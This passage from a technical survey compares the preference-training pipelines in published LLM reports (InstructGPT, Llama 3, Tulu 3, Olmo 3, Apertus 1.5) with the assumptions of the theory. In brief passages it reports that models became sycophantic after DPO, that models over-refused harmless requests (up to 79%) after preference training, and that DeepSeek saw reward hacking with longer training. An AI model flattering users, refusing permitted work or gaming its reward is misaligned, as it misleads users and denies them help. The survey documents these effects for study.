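Apart from any KL penalty, PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from the version that generated the current samples. Gao and colleagues note that this limit also slows the drift from the initial policy, and that it appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. They ran most of their PPO experiments with the explicit penalty set to zero.

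The details of this limit can decide whether training works at all. Li tested three versions of GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty. They differ in how they clip the probability ratios and in whether the loss works on single tokens or whole responses. On GSM8K, the untrained model scored 31.2%, SGRPO reached 58.0%, GSPO reached 39.6%, and CISPO fell to 5.2%. The GSPO and CISPO scores come from checkpoints after only one epoch, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but slow learning cannot explain why CISPO fell so far below the untrained model. No theorem on preference learning predicts this collapse, because the proofs assume that policy optimisation succeeds.

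Clipping cannot make up for unsuitable data. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work found that PPO with recorded responses and a fixed reference model performs about as well as offline DPO. Liu and colleagues changed the reference and the clipping, which let GRPO draw new samples less often. The sampling frequency, the reference update frequency and the strictness of clipping therefore probably need tuning together. This may be why studies that change one setting at a time reach different conclusions about PPO.

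## What published training reports describe

Developers of open models usually describe their training methods in a technical report with each release. The companies with the strongest closed models disclose little about their current training, so the public evidence comes mostly from open models. The most detailed accounts come from universities and non-profit institutes, whose models are weaker.

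### From human rankings to AI judges

OpenAI took most of the prompts for InstructGPT (2022) from users of earlier versions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, most from the supervised model and some from earlier PPO policies. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and ran PPO with a KL penalty. PPO lowered scores on some public language tests. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in updates on pretraining text reduced these losses without making the responses less appealing to labellers.

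Meta post-trained Llama 3 (2024) in six rounds. In each round, people compared responses from the latest models, and Meta used a reward model fitted to their judgements to pick the best of several samples for supervised fine-tuning. It then applied DPO with $\beta=0.1$, adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses with a weight of 0.2. Meta discarded pairs in which annotators saw little difference, and it trained mainly on the newest comparisons so that the responses resembled what the current model would write.

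Both choices resemble provable methods. The training rounds are close to the iterative algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, but without its uncertainty-seeking sampler. The supervised loss is the one that Liu and colleagues derived from pessimism. However, Meta used this loss for practical reasons. It kept the format of responses stable and stopped the probability of preferred responses from falling.

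In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) replaced human annotators with GPT-4o, which scored responses from a pool of models, including Tülu's own supervised model, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Ai2 then ran length-normalised DPO for one pass over the resulting preference pairs, and afterwards used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Many later developers follow a similar outline. For the Arabic-centred models in *Jais 2* (2026), a frontier model judged over 200,000 pairs.

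### Olmo 3: pairs from a strong and a weak model

In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 dropped even the AI judge for part of its data. The report covers Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

For Think, Ai2 used 200,000 prompts, mostly from its supervised data, covering chat, mathematics, code, science and safety. Qwen3 32B generated the preferred response to each prompt, and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, generated the rejected one. Ai2 assigned these labels without comparing the two responses. It filtered the preferred responses by topic and removed those that named another developer's model. It did not filter the rejected responses, since a bad response may still provide a useful contrast.

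The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either, and includes a proof for logistic regression. Ai2's ablation supports the hypothesis. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further supervised training on the 32B model's responses lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

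This result is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that a large difference in quality did not help when both responses were unlike the starting model's output. One possible explanation is that Qwen3's responses were not unusual for Olmo, whose supervised data already contained many reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model.

A short calculation shows what DPO learns from such pairs. Suppose that the strong model writes a response with probability $p_s(y\mid x)$ and the weak one with probability $p_w(y\mid x)$. Given one response from each, in unknown order, Bayes' rule gives

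$$P(y_1\text{ is the strong model's})=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_s(y_1\mid x)}{p_w(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_s(y_2\mid x)}{p_w(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $\log(p_s/p_w)$, so the labels satisfy the assumption exactly. However, the reward measures how typical a response is of the larger model rather than how good it is. DPO's optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p_s/p_w)^{1/\beta}$, so it exaggerates every systematic difference between the two models, whether or not the difference is useful.

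Suppose the strong model agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time, the weak model does so 50% of the time, and their responses don't differ in any other way. A policy that agreed half the time before training would agree 60% of the time after training with $\beta=1$, and 98% with $\beta=0.1$.

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rate was lower when the DPO data contained only pairs chosen by an AI judge than when it contained only pairs that matched a stronger model's response with a weaker model's.

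### Judged pairs, length and checkpoint selection

Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on both kinds of data. Of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs, about 125,000 were strong-weak pairs and another 125,000 came from GPT-4.1's judgments of responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 covered multi-turn conversations.

At first, Ai2's new judged pairs did no better than its old data, even though it had updated the judge and the response models since its previous release. Ai2 suspected that most of the responses were now too good to provide a contrast, so it always included weak models in the pool and used the worst response as the rejected one in each pair.

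| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous release | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and response models | 55.4 |
| Same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| Same, with the lowest-scoring response as the loser | 57.4 |
| Strong-weak pairs only | 57.6 |
| Strong-weak and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Ai2 concludes that the two sources complement each other, but most of the extra gain comes from one benchmark. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the combination scored 66.9, while strong-weak pairs alone scored 49.5. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination led by only about 1 point on average.

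The preferred responses also tended to be longer. In a fifth of the strong-weak pairs, the preferred response was longer by more than 564 tokens. For chat and multi-turn prompts, Ai2 kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the resulting model, which wrote shorter responses, ended up ahead after reinforcement learning. Ai2 suspects that it made better use of the fixed limit on response length.

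Ai2 controlled overoptimisation by limiting the amount of data. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped rising at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, after which more data hurt or did not help. Performance on competition mathematics had not levelled off. Ai2 therefore swept the learning rate and the number of pairs, training for one pass each time. The report cites theory in favour of early stopping, but Ai2 used benchmark scores to choose where to stop.

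Ai2 chose checkpoints for reinforcement learning using both their scores and a "vibe test", in which staff put a set of informal questions to the best ones. It started from two candidates, one with the highest average score and another with a slightly lower average that made a better impression.

### How well strong-weak pairs carry over

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested whether preferred responses from a weaker model can improve a stronger one, using Tülu 3's supervised 8B model. Training on preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter model matched training on Tülu 3's own preference data, scoring 0.4 points higher on average. Preferred responses from Llama-3.2-3B raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points, even though that model is worse than Tülu at GSM8K problems.

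*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports less encouraging results. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the OLMo 2 preference mix raised the average of seven benchmarks by 3.2 points, while pairs from a single strong model and a single weak one raised it by about 0.6. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the combination Ai2 used, raised it by 0.2 points. On Gemma-2-2B, those pairs added 0.3 points and the OLMo 2 mix added 3.8.

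The two small models had already been through their developers' instruction training, while Ai2 started from supervised checkpoints that had not been trained on preference data. This difference may matter. The formula above also suggests a reason to use several models. If every pair comes from the same two models, the data repeat the same differences and so cover few directions in feature space.

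The model's architecture can also affect whether DPO works. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs made the model less accurate than its supervised checkpoint, although the same recipe had worked on an ordinary network. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its sub-networks, and part of its training balances the load between them. Switching off this balancing during DPO removed the problem, a fix that no theorem in preference learning would have suggested.

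### Apertus 1.5: recorded pairs and fresh ones

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) is the newest detailed account of a preference training stage. Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre, with current versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Apertus's preference training comes after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, whereas Olmo 3's comes before it.

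The developers took the prompts from Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data and discarded the responses. They then removed examples that overlapped with their test sets or were too long, which left 245,898 prompts. Twenty-four models, with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, each generated a response to every prompt. Qwen3-235B scored each response from 1 to 5 on the same four criteria as Tülu 3, and the developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

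These are effectively strong-weak pairs. The preferred responses have an average score of 4.90, compared with 1.13 for the rejected ones. Three models with at most 4 billion parameters generated 73% of the rejected responses, and Qwen models generated 76% of the preferred ones. The judge is also a Qwen model and generated 22% of the preferred responses itself, so Xu and colleagues cannot rule out that it favours its own style.

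They used this dataset only for the 70B model, with one pass of length-normalised DPO at $\beta=25$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The loss divides $\beta$ by the length of the response, so its effective value for a 250-token response is 0.1.

Both models then went through online DPO with $\beta=0.1$. For each prompt, the 8B model generated twelve responses and the 70B model eight. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses again formed the pair. There was no reward model. On three public tests of judging ability, the smaller judge did at least as well as the judge used for the recorded pairs.

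Since the judge labels each new response, this stage is not offline in any of the usual senses. When the annotator is a model, new labels require only computation, so the limits of human labelling no longer force developers to work offline. The 8B run involved about 2.9 million judgements and took less than 12 hours on 24 nodes. However, labelling more responses does not fix the judge's blind spots.

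Xu and colleagues compared the options on intermediate checkpoints. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Model and benchmarks | Start | Recorded pairs | Fresh pairs | Recorded, then fresh | Both in every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, used during development | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 8B, held out | 49.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | not in this comparison | 55.6 |

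For the 8B model, fresh pairs were slightly better than recorded ones, and using both was better still. The combination lost its advantage when the comparison was repeated on the final supervised checkpoints, so the released 8B model used only fresh pairs. The benefit of fresh pairs was clearest on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit constraints. From the same supervised checkpoint, recorded pairs left the score at 80.0, while fresh pairs raised it to 86.1.

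Reinforcement learning had shortened the 70B model's average response from 367 to 253 tokens. Training on recorded pairs lengthened it to 501 tokens and doubled the chat score, but left 10.6% of outputs degenerate. Training on fresh pairs reduced degenerate outputs to 2.2% but kept responses short. Xu and colleagues therefore trained on recorded pairs first and fresh pairs second, after which responses averaged 495 tokens and 3.3% of outputs were degenerate.

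In an early sweep on the 8B model, a programming error meant that the "online" responses came from the starting policy throughout, instead of the current one. Training on these fresh pairs still beat training on recorded ones by 0.7 points, about the same as the 0.6-point lead in the table. This is weak evidence because the checkpoints and benchmarks differed, but it agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that training on responses from the starting model can provide much of the benefit of online training.

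### How Apertus's developers chose the settings

Xu and colleagues found the offline settings by trying 60 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size for ordinary DPO, using the previous generation's 8B model. The ten best combinations differed by only 0.5 points. The best gained 4.1 points over the supervised model, while length-normalised DPO gained 5.5.

Ordinary DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 5 to 38. This added 2 points to the average across sixteen benchmarks, about half of the method's gain. A developer who cares less about chat might therefore choose different settings from the same grid.

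Settings that worked at one model size failed at another. When Xu and colleagues applied the 8B model's online settings to the previous 70B model, responses shrank from 280 to 160 tokens and the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A learning rate less than half as high and a $\beta$ of 0.25 or 0.35 avoided both declines. For the released model, they lowered the learning rate but returned to $\beta=0.1$, after the offline stage had restored response length. The theorems do not cover how $\beta$ or the learning rate should change with model size.

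### What rising averages can hide

Preference training raised the 8B model's average on the development benchmarks from 49.3 to 54.8, and the 70B model's from 55.3 to 61.2. Part of the 8B gain came from reversing an earlier drop on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Reinforcement learning had lowered that score from 50.8 to 27.6, and preference training raised it to 75.5, which accounts for about 1.3 of the 5.5 points.

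Both models also began to refuse harmless requests as their safety scores rose. On the hard part of a benchmark for over-refusal, the 8B model's refusal rate was 3.6% after supervised training, 7.6% after reinforcement learning and 79.0% after preference training. The 70B model's rate went from 2.9% to 24.7% to 67.6% over the same stages. Some of these prompts should be refused, so only the trend is meaningful.

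About 11% of the preference prompts concern safety. They are an obvious possible cause of the over-refusal, but the published figures do not show what caused it. A developer who looked only at average benchmark scores, without testing for over-refusal separately, would have missed the problem.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem, which arose when the developers used human-written refusals as the preferred responses to unsafe requests. The supervised model assigned these refusals very low probability, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. The developers then instructed the supervised model to refuse and used its own refusals as the preferred responses, which avoided both effects. This reasoning is consistent with the controlled experiments on responses close to the starting policy. Apertus's online stage also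 used the model's own responses, so closeness alone evidently does not prevent over-refusal.

### Soft labels, merged checkpoints and preference rewards

A few developers use techniques that resemble methods from the theoretical literature. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO with a reward model that reflects human rankings on six criteria. The reward model supplies the probability that each response would win, rather than just a winner, so a 55% preference has a weak effect. These probabilities give the loss a finite target, as in the distillation methods of Fisch et al. and Zhang et al. The developers stopped training early, once their evaluation scores levelled off.

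Some developers average the weights of several models instead of choosing a single checkpoint. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes saving sixteen checkpoints, one every 100 steps, and trying averages in different proportions. Some mixtures favoured later checkpoints, and others favoured earlier ones because these tended to be more stable. Meta had also averaged models from several runs for Llama 3. The proofs concern the policy that minimises a loss, so they do not cover such averages.

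Some of the largest open models have no separate DPO stage. Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. Rules check some answers, a judge compares others with a reference answer, and a reward model fitted to human preferences scores the rest. *Jais 2* nonetheless lists Qwen3 among the models that used DPO.

The version of DeepSeek's R1 report that *Nature* published in 2025 gives more detail. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score, balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, and fitted a reward model for helpfulness. It used early stopping to limit overoptimisation. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but this reward applied only in the last 400, because DeepSeek had found by experience that longer training against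 it led to reward hacking.

### How much preference training still contributes

Ai2 tested DPO and reinforcement learning, separately and together, on Olmo 3 Think 7B. The supervised model averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks. The average rose to 72.7 with DPO alone, 71.9 with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. DPO therefore added nearly as much when reinforcement learning followed (2.2 points) as it did alone (2.6 points), though these are single runs.

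The two stages improve different skills, as the scores of the larger Instruct model, Olmo 3.1 32B, show.

| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFBench (following constraints) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO produced the whole gain in chat, and reinforcement learning then reversed about a third of it. On competition mathematics, reinforcement learning contributed more than twice as much as DPO. In Apertus, preference training raised the average more than reinforcement learning did at both model sizes. But the reinforcement-learning runs lasted only 480 and 180 steps, and the 8B model was still improving when its run ended.

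Preference training still matters for qualities that no program can check, and it can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It is no longer the main source of progress on problems with checkable answers.

### Practice against the assumptions of the proofs

The table sets five pipelines beside the conditions that the theorems require. Where developers use no explicit pessimism, it gives the nearest substitute.

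| Pipeline | Fixed sampling distribution | Bradley-Terry labels | Coverage of the final policy | Explicit pessimism | Exact optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No, several versions of the model wrote responses | Assumed, for human rankings split into dependent pairs | Mostly the supervised model's responses | None; KL penalty | No, PPO |
| Llama 3 | No, new responses each round | Assumed, after removing near-ties | Responses from recent versions | None; supervised loss | No, averages of several runs |
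| Tülu 3 | Fixed dataset, mixed pool of models | Assumed, for an AI judge's scores | Partly the model's own responses | None; DPO's reference policy | No, one pass |
| Olmo 3 | Fixed for strong-weak pairs, but selected for judged pairs | Exact for unfiltered strong-weak pairs, but with the wrong reward | Other models' responses | None; limited data | No, stopped early |
| Apertus 1.5 | No, the online stage follows the policy | Broken by selecting best and worst | The model's own responses in the online stage | None; DPO's reference policy | No, one pass |

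None of the developers in the table uses a confidence set, an uncertainty penalty or an adversarial reward. Early stopping, supervised losses and fresh samples serve some of the same purposes, but developers adopt them because they improve benchmark scores.

Selecting the best and worst of many responses departs furthest from the theory. The proofs assume that the pair is chosen first and its label is then drawn at random. Here, the scores determine both the pair and the label, so the lower-scored response never wins by chance. As a result, the labels don't reflect the size of the reward gap, and no finite gap minimizes the logistic loss. Selection also favours responses that the judge overrates, which is the error that pessimism is meant to limit.

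Practice comes closest to theory on coverage. Llama 3's rounds and Apertus's online stage both supply comparisons near the current policy, as the bounds for iterative training require. But Meta and the Apertus developers chose these schemes by comparing results, and neither estimated a concentrability coefficient.

### Failed runs and confounded comparisons

Technical reports mostly describe the recipe that worked. Ai2's account of its unsuccessful first attempt at judged pairs is an exception, and readers can learn more about the data from it than from the final score. Without such accounts, they cannot tell whether a method, including the pessimistic algorithms, is absent because it failed or because nobody tried it.

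A reported failure can also come from an error in the training setup rather than from the method. The last training stage of Apertus 8B uses a judge's written feedback about how to follow a published charter. The same stage made the 70B model worse at mathematics, so Xu and colleagues released that model without it. They later traced the damage to inconsistent tokenizer settings, and the stage ran stably once they fixed them.

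Even careful ablations often change several things at once. Apertus's recorded and fresh pairs came from different response models and judges, and the two DPO stages differed in length normalisation, $\beta$, learning rate and batch size. The comparison shows which complete recipe did better but cannot isolate the value of on-policy data. Developers also choose settings using the benchmarks they report. Training on recorded pairs raised the 8B model's scores by 2.6 points on the development benchmarks but only 1.5 on the held-out ones.
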